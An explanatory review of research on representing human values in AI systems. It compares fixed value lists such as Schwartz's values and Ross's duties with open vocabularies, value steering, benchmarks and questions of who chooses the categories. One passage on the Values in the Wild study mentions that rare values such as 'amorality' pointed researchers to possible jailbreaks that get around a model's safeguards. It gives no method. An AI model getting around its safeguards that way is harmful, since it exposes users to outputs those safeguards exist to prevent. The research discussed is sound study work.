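The difficulty of steering models away from conformity may have more to do with the prompt than with the value. In a smaller test on scenarios from ValueNet, models told to reject conformity still averaged 4.7. When the prompt instead told them to reject its two narrower parts, obeying rules and not upsetting others, their average fell to −1.7.

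Steering worked about as well on questions that had little to do with the value, because the models brought it in anyway. This is good for control, but a model told to value tradition may then appeal to tradition where hardly anyone would. When Kim and colleagues gave two models a target for benevolence at the start of a 100-turn conversation, the models' answers gradually drifted back toward neutral.

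### Several targets at once

Because people care about more than one thing, Kim and colleagues also set targets for several values at once. The effects of similar values roughly added up, but when values were opposed, models tended to express one at the expense of the other. When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models often moved sharply on one and barely on the other, although Kim and colleagues expected both to fall equally. Schwartz's theory gives a reason to expect an uneven result, because conformity and hedonism are far apart on the circle, and many ways of rejecting conformity involve doing what one enjoys.

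When the prompt set five targets (one +2, two +1, one −1 and one −2), the answer depended mostly on which value had the +2. Negative targets usually weakened a value without reversing it. For instance, a +2 target for universalism pulled benevolence toward neutral even when benevolence's target was −2. It could also lower conformity when the prompt asked for slightly more conformity.

This may not be a failure of the models. The prompts limited answers to 100 words, and a question about charity leaves little room to express five values. A person who loves pleasure and cares slightly about achievement would probably also talk about pleasure. Still, a developer can't assume that each value on the list can be adjusted independently. If a user's profile is set to strong universalism and slight conformity, the conformity setting may have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one.

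### Predicting what groups think

Kim and colleagues also used the system to predict how 22 groups of Americans answer survey questions from the OpinionQA dataset. They scored each group's answers in 5% of the data and combined the scores into a value profile. They then put the profile in a prompt and had a model predict the group's most common answer to other questions. For comparison, they used a basic prompt that gave only the group's name.

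| Model | Group name only | Value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

The average gains are modest and uneven. Phi-4 improved from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups, while GLM-4 fell from 62.5% to 58.7% on regional groups. Across the three models and eight kinds of group, the profile improved results in 17 of 24 cases and worsened them in seven.

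Even these gains are hard to attribute to the value lists, because the profile contains information from the group's own answers and the basic prompt doesn't. A fairer test would put some of those answers directly into the prompt. If that worked just as well, the gains would be due to the answers themselves rather than to translating them into values.

### Independent directions or a circle

Kim and colleagues judge their embedding partly by how independent the values are. They compute a direction for each value by subtracting the average embedding of opposing texts from that of supporting texts. The score for two values is 1 − |c|, where c is the cosine between their directions. It is 1 if the directions are at right angles, and 0 if they are identical or exactly opposite. They don't train the embedding to optimize this score, but they treat a high score as a success.

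Schwartz's theory instead predicts that neighboring values point in similar directions and opposite values in opposite ones, but both patterns lower the score. If ten values were spaced evenly around a circle, the average score would be only about 0.4. An embedding that reproduced Schwartz's circle perfectly would therefore score much worse than one in which the ten values were unrelated.

The tree causes a similar problem. Universalism and self-direction are neighbors on the circle but belong to different top-level branches. The first stage of training therefore does no more to place universalism near self-direction than near power, its opposite.

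There is good evidence that the values aren't independent, in people or in models. *Value Faces* (2026) measured the values people expressed in conversation and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighboring values and −0.17 between opposing ones. Schwartz predicts this pattern, though the correlations are small. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* identified ten value directions inside a model, and two dimensions capture 72.5% of the variation among them. If the directions were equally long and independent, two dimensions would capture only about 22%.

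*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It compares seven ways of steering a model through its activations, using about 26,000 examples for 20 values (Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity). Four methods find a direction by comparing activations for answers that express a value with those for neutral answers. The other three search for a change that makes the model prefer answers that express the value.

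In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the similarities between directions from the first four methods correlated with those predicted by the circle at 0.27 to 0.51. For the other three methods, the correlations were at most 0.12 and not statistically significant, although these methods steered the target value about as well. The methods that matched the circle better also had more predictable side effects, because steering toward one value tended to strengthen its neighbors and weaken its opposites.

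Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the best correlation. This overstates the certainty, because the 190 pairs of values come from only 20 directions and so aren't independent. Some of the example texts express several values at once, which could make neighboring values look alike, but the difference between the two groups of methods remained when the researchers favored texts with a single value and when they reworded all the texts. The match was weaker after chat training, falling from 0.51 to 0.33 for the best method.

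Independence is therefore a poor standard for an embedding meant to represent Schwartz's values. It would make more sense for someone who wanted to control each value separately, but the results with several targets suggest that models don't allow this. The choice does little damage to the main steering results, which come from prompts and the database. It matters more for the group profiles, where Kim and colleagues use the embedding to decide how much each answer counts toward each value.

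### A longer list, with six values per question

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, avoid competing targets by steering toward one value at a time. Their system starts from a list of 31 values:

- Schwartz's ten basic values
- six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and long-term orientation
- seven moral theories or traditions, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and ubuntu
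- four concerns from AI safety: fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness
- four values that the researchers consider neglected in work on WEIRD populations: face, karma, honor and spirituality.

For each question, the system scores the relevance of every value using a program trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and keeps the top six. A small model then writes six answers, with a different value's direction added to the model's activations for each one. Another model combines the answers into an Overton-style summary, picks the one that fits a requested perspective, or uses them to estimate how opinion is distributed.

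This list mixes very different kinds of things. Utilitarianism is a theory of how to decide what to do, and in its classical form it is monist about value. Listing it beside benevolence treats a view about how all considerations combine as if it were one of them. Toxicity and harmfulness are things to avoid. The mixture may be useful for generating varied answers, but the list doesn't represent any one theory of value.

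In one example, the question is whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The system selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The reference answer lists protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. None of the system's six selections is specifically about property or the environment, though the system could have chosen universalism, which includes protecting nature.

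A value also has no influence if the system never selects it. In the tests of Overton-style answers, harmfulness was among the top six values for 66% of situations and commonsense morality for 53%, but ubuntu and face were each selected for less than 1%. Some of the other additions were selected more often, with Confucianism at 22% and karma at 15%. The selection program may have little information about what ubuntu means. If so, adding it to the list did almost nothing to broaden the answers.

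Zheng and colleagues compared their selection with six random values and with Schwartz's ten, mostly on health questions. The table averages their results over six models.

| | Six random values | Schwartz's ten | Six selected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values covered by the answer | 34.7% | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when steered to a perspective | 48.3% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Distance from the distribution of human answers (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

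The selected values did best on average, and their advantage was most consistent in matching the distribution of human answers. On the other two measures they barely beat Schwartz's ten values, which did better on coverage for two of the six models and on accuracy for three. Without steering, the same models covered 26.9% of the reference values, so most of the gain in coverage came from writing several answers steered toward different values rather than from choosing the right values. Selection does save work, because the system writes six answers instead of ten.

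### Inferring values from a user's choices

VALUEFLOW and VISPA can work from a named value. An AI agent that books appointments or reviews contracts for someone may instead have to infer the person's values from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this or pick up on superficial features of the choices. It pairs six of Ross's duties and five of Schwartz's values with features that people rated as shallow, such as formal or informal language.

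The design first ties a value to a feature and then separates them. One of their examples concerns someone choosing between AI legal assistants:

1. The model sees a series of past choices. Each time, the user prefers an assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and sends few updates.
2. The model then sees a new choice with the features swapped. One assistant avoids harm but sends few updates, and the other corrects past errors and sends frequent updates.
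3. The model predicts which one the user will choose. If it picks the assistant that avoids harm, it has followed the value, and if it picks the other, it has followed the feature.

The "deep value generalization rate" is the share of predictions that follow the value, so a model that guessed at random would score 0.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues put about 12,000 such questions to each of nine models. Every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an average of 0.30. The rate was almost the same whether the models saw 5, 20 or 40 past choices. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

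This shows that when a value and a surface feature explain someone's choices equally well, these models usually follow the feature. That isn't necessarily wrong, because the user in the example always got both harm avoidance and frequent updates, and nothing in the past choices indicates which one mattered. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. They also never had people do the same task, so people might score below 0.5 as well.

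The way they produced the texts may also have favored the features. They had a language model write the options and told it never to name either value, but they let it name the features. An option could therefore mention "frequent updates" outright, while the link between "avoid potential pitfalls" and non-maleficence had to be inferred.

In a follow-up experiment on a smaller sample, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences. The result is more worrying because this instruction removes most of the ambiguity, yet the average rate rose only to 0.33. Asking for a short explanation before the answer lowered the rate to 0.25, and the explanations often mentioned the surface features.

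The models could recognize the values in the texts. When told which value a user preferred, they picked the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The models had difficulty working out the value from examples. A developer who wants an agent to respect someone's values would therefore do better to name those values than to rely on past choices, at least with models like these. The result may not hold for current models, because all nine models tested are now old and the explanations were limited to 50 words, much less than current models can use to reason about a problem.

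The rate also varied by value. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Models tended to follow a value more often if they had rated it as distinct from other values and not widely held. This is only a correlation, but it fits the other evidence that overlap between values is a problem for methods that treat each value separately.

### What the benchmark left out of the lists

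Ashkinaze and colleagues had to drop some entries to make the lists apply to AI agents. They left out gratitude because it wasn't clear what a grateful assistant should do differently, and their trial texts about it were poor. They also left out the five values that Schwartz classes as personal: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. They kept the five he classes as social: security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

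These five form one half of Schwartz's circle, so the benchmark leaves out the opposite of every value that remains. For example, it can set benevolence against security but not against achievement. It therefore can't show how models handle the conflicts that are central to Schwartz's theory. It also pairs values only within a list, so no question sets one of Ross's duties against one of Schwartz's values.

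The researchers also rewrote the definitions, and several of Ross's duties changed a lot:

| Duty | Ross | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keep promises, including the implicit promise not to lie | Be honest and truthful |
| Reparation | Make up for wrongs one has done | Correct past errors |
| Justice | Match happiness to what people deserve | Consider how consequences are distributed |
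| Beneficence | Make others better off | Maximize aggregate good |

Fixing a wrong citation in a contract would count as reparation under the new definition, even if nobody had been wronged. The change to beneficence is more serious, because a duty to maximize the total good is much closer to Moore's theory, which Ross rejected. Such a duty already takes account of any harm an agent does, so non-maleficence looks less like a separate duty and more like part of beneficence.

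The benchmark therefore can't show whether either list contains the right values. Its method would work with any set of values that people can distinguish from surface features. It also relies on the assumption that a choice that doesn't follow the listed value follows something shallow, which isn't always true. Someone who keeps choosing frequent updates may want to stay in control of their own affairs, which is close to self-direction, one of the values the researchers removed. Their opening example is a patient who values autonomy and so prefers doctors who explain the options, but none of the benchmark's eleven values covers autonomy.

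## Naming values case by case instead of fixing the list

Besides autonomy, fixed lists leave out honor, face, karma and spirituality, which Zheng and colleagues added to Schwartz's ten values. The lists also leave out the ideals about relationships in Confucianism and in ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through their ties to others.

Schwartz's theory covers some of this, but not very well. The 2012 version includes face, but only as a part of power that concerns one's own image. Suppose a dinner guest notices the host's mistake and says nothing, to spare the host embarrassment. The guest is protecting someone else's face, which has little to do with power. A classifier with ten labels might choose conformity, which includes not upsetting others, but it could give the same label to someone who obeys parking rules. Or suppose a daughter turns down a job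 abroad to look after her parents. Benevolence covers her concern for their welfare, but not her belief that a daughter owes this to her parents. Ross's duty of gratitude comes closer, though she may think she would owe them this care even if they had done little for her.

Zheng and colleagues accept that even their 31 values may miss some that matter in particular cultures. Kasirzadeh argues that the problem is much bigger than a few missing entries. She divides pluralistic alignment into five choices: what counts as a value, whose values to use, how to measure them, how to combine them, and what makes the result legitimate. She concludes that the space of possible pluralistic values is "vastly larger than typically recognized". Four options for each choice would give 1,024 combinations. Citing Schwartz settles one or two of the five choices at most. These combinations are ways of setting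 up a system, though, so their number doesn't show how many values a good list would need.

The main alternative is an open vocabulary, in which a model or a person names the values in each case instead of choosing them from a list.

### GPT-4's values for 31,000 situations

The early large example is ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*. Sorensen and colleagues built it in 2023 and used it to train their model, Kaleido:

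1. They started with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gave moral judgments. They filtered out badly written and irrelevant ones, cut toxic and sexual content to 5% of the total, and kept 31,000.
2. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties at stake in each situation. It explained each one and said whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either.
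3. Kaleido learned from these lists to generate values, rights and duties, to judge their relevance and valence, and to explain them.
4. For a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidates. The system drops those with low relevance scores, removes near-duplicates, and returns about eight.

For "gambling with my boss", the output includes professionalism and financial well-being, which oppose it, and personal enjoyment, which supports it.

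| | Total | Distinct | Average per situation | Average uses of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 | 23 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 | 11 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 | 6 |

These are counts of different wordings, so 12,800 of them don't amount to 12,800 basic duties. There are so many because Kaleido's duties often include details of the situation, such as "duty to maintain a professional relationship with your boss". Ross would probably derive this duty from more basic ones, as he did with the duty to obey the law. His list may therefore cover duties it doesn't name. An open vocabulary clearly adds detail, but whether it also adds basic values has to be shown case by case.

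### How people rated GPT-4's values and Kaleido's

Crowdworkers checked a tenth of ValuePrism. All three annotators rated 91% of the items as good, and all three accepted the valence of 87%. The researchers also asked the annotators to suggest anything missing, which they did only 0.35% of the time.

The 91% is good evidence that GPT-4 rarely names something irrelevant, but the 0.35% is much weaker evidence that it names everything that matters. Thinking of a missing value takes more effort than approving one already listed, and people who have just read seven plausible items may think mostly of similar ones, as with the additions to Schwartz's survey.

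Sorensen and colleagues also recruited 613 people from a range of demographic groups to review 683 items in 100 situations. They found no significant differences between groups in how often people agreed with the items. But some groups were small (34 people identified as Hispanic or Latino), so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. It also couldn't show whether people in other countries would notice different omissions, because everyone lived in the United States.

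For more direct evidence of coverage, the researchers extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found all but one in ValuePrism. The declaration probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, so coverage might be worse for less famous documents. The check also depends on a fixed list, because measuring coverage requires something to compare against.

People preferred the lists from the standard 3-billion-parameter version of Kaleido to GPT-4's 55.5% of the time overall and 65.1% of the time for coverage. Length probably explains part of this, since Kaleido listed 8.2 items on average and GPT-4 listed 7. A version of Kaleido that listed about 11 items won 86.1% of the comparisons on coverage, while one that listed 5 won only 27.4%. But length can't explain everything, because a much smaller version of Kaleido listed 8.1 items and still lost to GPT-4 overall.

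Kaleido predicts valence well, with people accepting 92% of the standard version's labels, but it predicts relevance much less well. The researchers asked 18 people whether each of 700 items was relevant and compared the share who said yes with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31 across the five model sizes, and was lowest for the largest. This weakness matters because Kaleido relies on relevance when it adapts to a changed detail in a situation or combines values into a verdict.

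Sorensen and colleagues give a likely reason. The training data counted items as relevant to a situation if GPT-4 had listed them for it, and took irrelevant items from GPT-4's lists for other situations. Kaleido therefore learned to predict something closer to whether GPT-4 would list a value than whether people would find it relevant. If GPT-4 tends to leave loyalty out of its lists for stories about money, Kaleido learns to rate loyalty as irrelevant to them.

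A model that can name any value might also invent a justification for anything. The researchers tested Kaleido for this with ten situations they considered clearly bad and ten they considered clearly good. It produced nothing in favor of the bad ones and nothing against the good ones. This is reassuring, but 20 extreme cases are weak evidence of how it handles less obvious ones.

### Values in real conversations with Claude

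In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for values in real conversations with the company's model, Claude. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values behind each answer. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match their role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

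This produced 3,307 names for Claude's values. The researchers used embeddings to group them into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

More than half of the values expressed were practical or epistemic. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Huang and colleagues report that all of Schwartz's values seem to have equivalents in their taxonomy, such as "playfulness and humor" for stimulation. But few of the frameworks for human values they examined include anything like "logical coherence".

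This is a good reason to use a different list for describing assistants. It doesn't show that Schwartz overlooked basic human values, because Huang and colleagues count any normative consideration that seems to influence an answer as a value. That includes clarity and thoroughness, which many people would call ways of doing a task well rather than values.

The open vocabulary was especially useful for finding rare and undesirable values. Names such as "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" appeared in less than 0.16% of cases and led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A classifier limited to Schwartz's goals has no label for either value. The names were also more specific to the subject. Claude's answers tended to express "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.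 Autonomy appeared as "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education.

A Claude model did the labeling, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which Anthropic trains its models to have. The 98.8% figure doesn't rule this out, because it measures only whether the labels fit, and another labeler might have chosen different ones that also fit. For example, a person might have written "tact" where Claude wrote "professionalism", and a reviewer could reasonably accept either. The labels are also short English phrases, whatever language the conversation was in, which may hide differences between cultures. The method needs conversations with real users, so a developer can't use it before releasing a model.

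### A new short list from models' own words

Researchers can also use an open vocabulary to build a new fixed list. Psychologists have long built lists of personality traits and values from dictionaries, on the hypothesis that people develop words for the differences that matter to them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to text written by models.

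They extracted value-laden statements from the text, used Kaleido to name the values behind them, and removed duplicates, keeping the more common name. Then they measured these values in 33 models, each with 21 different prompts, which gave them 693 "subjects". Finally, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds a few dimensions along which many scores vary together. They arrived at five factors:

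- Social responsibility includes equity, empathy and teamwork.
- Risk-taking includes boldness and adventure, and counts stability negatively.
- Rule-following includes order, prudence and reliability.
- Self-competence includes confidence and achievement.
- Rationality includes objectivity, logic and neutrality.

Ye and colleagues compared these with Schwartz's ten values and with his four broader groups. CFI and RMSEA are standard measures of how well a proposed grouping fits the data. The last row shows how accurately scores on each list predicted which of two models was safer.

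| | Five new factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy in predicting safety | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

The new factors did best on CFI and worst, by a small margin, on RMSEA. Psychologists usually look for a CFI of at least 0.9, so none of the three fits well. The comparison also gave the new factors an advantage. Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the data, removed values that didn't fit clearly into one factor, and tested the result on the other half. For Schwartz, they used an embedding model to assign the same value names to his categories, so they tested his list on a vocabulary they had selected to fit the new factors. The safety result is more useful because it concerns something outside the vocabulary, but the margins of error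 overlap a lot.

Each of the 21 prompts was an instruction to a model to emphasize some value, like the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues. If the prompts came from the same source as those anchors, much of the variation among the 693 subjects originally came from Schwartz's list.

Ye and colleagues defend their choice of Kaleido by citing the 91% approval rate and the 0.35% rate of missing values, but these figures describe GPT-4's lists in ValuePrism, not Kaleido's output. The figures also come from everyday situations, such as gambling with one's boss, while Ye and colleagues applied Kaleido to statements from model answers. There is little direct evidence that Kaleido covers the values in such statements.

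### Asking people what they pay attention to

People can name their values themselves. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that a single word such as "honesty" or "freedom" doesn't give a model enough guidance. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding those that are only a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

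In their method, a chatbot interviews people about a specific question, such as how to respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they attended to, then writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of those things. A fixed list might have one entry for honesty, but this method can produce several cards for it, because one person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

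Participants then say whether one card is wiser than another for a given context. A card is wiser than another if someone who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, perhaps because the first balances the second with another concern. The answers form a "moral graph", with cards as points and judgments of wisdom as links.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Cards from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had designated them as experts.

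The detailed cards can make opponents seem closer together. "Pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader" are hard to combine, but a model could both encourage the girl to make her own decision and help her find someone with more life experience to talk to. It isn't clear how much of the disagreement this removes, because some people on each side want to rule out particular choices, and a card about what to attend to may leave that out. The chatbot writes the cards, so the way it describes values could influence what people endorse. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work, so the trial shows that people liked the process but doesn't show whether it improves a model's answers.

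A "value profile" goes without value names altogether and describes a person's values in free text. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings, for instance of whether comments are toxic, and write such a description. A second model used it to predict the person's other ratings. To measure how much a profile helps, they calculated

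information in the profile = H(ratings | questions) − H(ratings | questions, profile)

where H is the model's average prediction error, measured as log loss. If the error fell by 0.10 with all of the person's earlier ratings and by 0.07 with the profile, the profile would preserve 70% of the useful information.

The best profiles preserved more than 70% on all four large datasets. They were also more informative than demographic details on four of the five datasets that included such details. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation predicts a lot. This is strong evidence that a short description of someone's values can predict their judgments better than their age, sex and race. But the researchers didn't compare the profiles with scores on Schwartz's ten values, so the results don't show that free text is more informative than a fixed list.

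Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared one profile. For toxicity ratings and political opinions, eight shared profiles worked about as well as individual ones. ValuePrism was much harder to divide into groups, which they attribute to its 4,000 values that "resist categorization". The "raters" in that dataset appear to be the values GPT-4 generated, each with its valences for different situations, so the result describes GPT-4's vocabulary more than disagreement between people. The researchers also accept that their method may have failed to find the right groups. Still, a small number of categories may be enough for some kinds of disagreement and not for others.

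### From 301 labels back to five theories

Researchers who start with an open vocabulary of values often return to fixed theories to report their results. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and name the values behind each action. In one, a guest who dislikes a dish a friend has cooked can eat it out of care or refuse it out of honesty.

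Chiu and colleagues then removed every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301. They sorted these into the categories of five theories: the cultural dimensions of the World Values Survey, the moral foundations, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Aristotle's virtues, and Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. They used five theories because no single one covers all fundamental values, and they wanted to interpret the models' choices "at a manageable scale".

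This made it possible to compare models. For example, on 1,360 of the dilemmas, GPT-4 Turbo favored truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral 8x7B went against it by 9.7%. (Both models are now old.) Such a difference would be hard to see with 301 separate labels, many of them near-synonyms.

But the cutoff removed any value that appeared in less than about 0.2% of the dilemmas, and those rare values are a large part of what an open vocabulary adds. If GPT-4 had mentioned karma in 90 dilemmas, the results would not show it. The mapping also changes what the labels mean. Plutchik's theory classifies emotions, so it treats trust as an emotion, though trust could equally well be a value or a feature of a relationship.

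Chiu and colleagues also use the categories to describe GPT-4. Under the moral foundations, fairness accounts for 35% of the dilemmas and purity for much less, which they interpret as a strong preference for fairness. Other explanations are just as plausible. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas around actions from an existing dataset, which may contain few situations involving purity, or the fairness category may include more of the 301 names.

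To check that the dilemmas were realistic, the researchers compared some of them with posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For five closely matching posts, the top comments reflected about 60% of the values GPT-4 had named. This suggests that GPT-4 names many of the values people care about, but it doesn't show how many of the commenters' values GPT-4 missed, which would be a better test of coverage.

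### What open vocabularies lose

The main drawback of an open vocabulary is that results become hard to compare. If one chatbot expresses "authenticity" in 6% of its answers and another expresses "sincerity" in 6%, a researcher has to decide whether the chatbots differ in values or only in wording. The same name can also mean different things. Authenticity was the value Claude's users stated most often, and it came up most when they wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications. Many of them may have wanted text that didn't sound fake, whereas the values card called "Embodied Authenticity" is about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky.

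Clustering the names reduces the problem within a study but not between studies. If another company applied Anthropic's method to its own chatbot, it would get different clusters, and its top-level categories might not be practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. It could sort its results into Anthropic's published taxonomy instead, but the taxonomy would then be a fixed list, with any gaps that came from building it on one week of conversations with Claude.

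Open vocabularies also inherit the categories of the model that generates them. GPT-4's answers to one set of prompts became ValuePrism, which was used to train Kaleido. Kaleido then supplied the names for Ye and colleagues and candidate texts for VALUEFLOW. Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on a collection of benchmarks that includes data from *Value Kaleidoscope*. If GPT-4 rarely names face as a value, all of these projects may underrepresent it, and their agreement wouldn't be evidence that face is unimportant. *Model Plurality*, a 2024 position paper, warns more generally that AI models could "homogenize the very ontologies with which we think".

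Schwartz's list reflects its author's assumptions too, but he published his reasons for including each value and the evidence for dropping spirituality, so critics can argue with him. If GPT-4 named honesty 500 times and honor twice, nobody could inspect what caused the difference. Researchers can at least check how much the values depend on who or what names them, by having models from different developers and people from several countries name values for the same situations.

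### Who decides on the categories

Even a perfect open vocabulary wouldn't settle who gets to choose the categories. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a system can give many different answers even though the people it affects had no part in choosing its categories. He distinguishes "outcome pluralism", which is variety in a system's outputs, from "procedural pluralism", which gives people a say over its categories, evidence and revision. A model that can answer from the standpoint of each of Schwartz's ten values has outcome pluralism, but it lacks procedural pluralism if someone who cares about karma can't get it added to the list.

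Mushkani calls the failure "ontological flattening". A system turns a contested idea into a fixed category, hides the disagreement about it, and gives the people affected no way to challenge it. One of his examples is a project on images of public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The researchers then trained a model on majority votes between pairs of images. People preferred the trained model's images, but many comparisons had been neutral. A neutral answer can mean that two concerns balance, or that a picture can't show whether a place is safe, and a simple preference for one image loses this information.

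The evidence is limited to three of Mushkani's own projects on cities and 11 expert interviews. He presents the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether his remedies work. But the basic point doesn't depend on the cases. Community groups helped choose the six criteria, while the people whose conversations researchers score for benevolence and power usually had no say in the list.

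The argument also applies to open vocabularies. People affected by a system have no more say over GPT-4's 4,200 values than over Schwartz's ten. Moral graph elicitation gives people more say because participants describe their own values and judge each other's, although researchers still choose the questions and the format of the cards. Kasirzadeh adds that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that treating one version as right for everyone would conflict with pluralist principles.

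Mushkani accepts short lists if their scope is limited, the reasons for them are documented, known alternatives and disagreements stay on record, and people can appeal or ask for revisions. The established lists meet some of these conditions. Schwartz documented his reasons, and the moral foundations theorists offered a prize for changing their list. Language model researchers often don't meet the condition on scope, because they present scores on ten values as a model's values in general, and they rarely offer any way to appeal.

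There is a good case for keeping a shared list on these terms, because it makes results comparable and lets people see what is on the list and object to omissions. Researchers can also measure what the list leaves out. They could first let people and several models name values freely, then sort those values into the list and publish the ones that don't fit, along with how often each came up. Chiu and colleagues did most of this, but they did not keep the rare values, which this method requires. If honor or filial duty kept appearing among the values that don't fit, that would be a much better reason to add it than a researcher's guess.

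## Whether a fixed list can represent dependence on context

Adding honor to a list still leaves open what honor requires in a particular case and how much it should count. A value can depend on context in several ways, which the example of lying to a friend helps to separate:

- A value may be relevant in one case and not in another. Honesty counts against lying to a friend about her wedding dress. It has no bearing on bluffing her at poker, because the players have agreed to be deceived.
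- The valence of a value may change. Kindness supports the lie about the dress an hour before the wedding, but it opposes a lie about a contract that would cost her money.
- The weight of a value may change. Honesty opposes the lies about the dress and the contract, but it counts for much more in the case of the contract.
- The meaning of a value may change. Honesty between strangers may require only that they say nothing false, while a close friend may also have to volunteer an unwelcome opinion.

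### Fixed names with changing weights

A simple score shows what a list needs in order to represent each of these:

S(a, c) = Σᵥ wᵥ(c) × sᵥ(a, c)

Here a is an act, c is the case, and the sum covers every value v on the list. The weight w is zero or more. The support s runs from −1 (the value fully opposes the act) to 1 (it fully supports it), and it is 0 if the value isn't relevant. A positive total favors the act. With invented numbers, the three cases might look like this:

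| | Honesty: weight | Honesty: support | Kindness: weight | Kindness: support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the dress | 0.4 | −1 | 0.6 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Lie about the contract | 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Bluff at poker | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Relevance depends on context when s is zero in some cases and not in others. Valence does when s changes sign, as it does for kindness between the dress and the contract. Weight does when w differs from case to case. Meaning has no term of its own because it affects how someone works out s. A carefully worded evasion gets a 0 if honesty means avoiding false statements, but a −1 if it means not misleading anyone. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether a change in them comes from the facts or from the definition.

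A fixed list of values doesn't require fixed weights. A developer could keep Schwartz's ten values and weight them differently in every conversation. Researchers who measure a model's value profile once and expect it to predict behavior everywhere make the stronger assumption that the weights are the same in all cases.

But if the weights can vary without limit, the list predicts almost nothing. If honesty fully opposes an act and kindness fully supports it, the score is the weight of kindness minus the weight of honesty, so a researcher who can choose new weights after seeing each verdict can match any verdict. The list would still imply that an act is acceptable if some values support it and none oppose it, but not if the researcher can also choose how strongly each value supports or opposes the act.

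To predict anything about conflicts, the weights have to follow from something that can be identified in advance. For example, the weight of honesty might rise with how much the listener stands to lose by relying on the answer. This rule lets the weight vary a lot, but it also implies that lying about a used car's brakes is worse than lying about its previous owner's hobbies, even if nobody has judged those cases before. The philosophical debate about context is largely about whether rules like this exist and how many of them there are. (The score also assumes that values have weights at all, which some believers in incommensurability deny.)

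### Ross on weights that only judgment can settle

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, describes duties whose weights vary. A person can be another's friend, debtor, child or fellow citizen, and each relationship creates a prima facie duty that is "more or less incumbent on me according to the circumstances". Ross compares reaching a verdict on the whole act to judging a poem's overall beauty, which nobody does by reasoning from a list of its good and bad features. The lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* quote the passage where he borrows Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

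In Ross's view, each duty always moves the score in the same direction, but its weight varies with context. Having made a promise always counts in favor of keeping it, even when something else matters more.

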